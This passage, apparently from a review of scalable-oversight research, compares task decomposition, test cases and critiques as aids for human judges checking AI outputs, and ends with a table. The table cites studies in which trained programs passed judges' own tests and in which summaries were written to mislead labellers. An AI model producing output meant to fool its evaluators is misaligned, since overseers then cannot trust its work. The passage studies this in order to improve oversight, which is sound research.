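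In the same study, combining human and AI ratings was more accurate (89.3%) than using people (80.6%) or the AI (87.7%) alone. This is a larger gain than Xu and colleagues found, but it comes from a single task that suits people well because they can look things up.

Jain and colleagues did not compare decomposition, test cases and critiques, but their result suggests a difference between them. A test case can work like evidence, because it shows what a program does and leaves the person to decide whether that is right. A critique usually includes a verdict, since reporting a flaw implies that the answer is bad. A subtask can provide either evidence or a verdict. "When did this director's first film come out?" has a factual answer, while the pre-filled question about which reply was better revealed the verdict.

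If this is right, developers could improve all three methods by withholding the model's conclusion. A critic could quote the two lines of code that conflict, or supply an input on which the program fails, and let the judge draw the conclusion. Shi and colleagues also consider it promising to show evidence without a verdict. Like Tufano and colleagues, they suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice. No study has yet tested either idea directly with all three methods.

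### The three methods side by side

Until someone runs such a test, the best guide is what the judge has to do under each method. The entries below draw on the studies of each method, so they describe strengths and weaknesses but don't rank the methods.

| | Task decomposition | Test cases | Critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge must be able to do | Judge each part, and notice when correct parts don't add up to a correct whole | Say what the right output is for a given input | Tell a real flaw from a false alarm, and keep looking for flaws that the critic missed |
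| Suitable tasks | Tasks with fairly independent parts, such as programs made of separate functions or questions that need several facts | Programs and database queries whose outputs people can read | Almost any task, including prose, if the judge can check the criticism against a source or by running code |
| Typical failure | The error lies between the parts, or the split leaves out the question that matters | No test covers the faulty case, or the expected output is wrong | The critic misses the flaw, or persuades the judge of one that isn't there |
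| Cost | The judge's time for every part, plus the work of combining the results | Computing time to find revealing inputs, then a short question for the judge | Little to produce, but about a minute of the labeller's time for each additional flaw in the study of summaries |
| Testing on misleading answers | Ought used false claims about film reviews. The best rule accepted 1 of 25, but also rejected 14 of 24 true claims. | Wen and colleagues' trained programs often passed tests that the judges wrote themselves. The judges had no tests from a model. | Saunders and colleagues used summaries written to mislead. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. |
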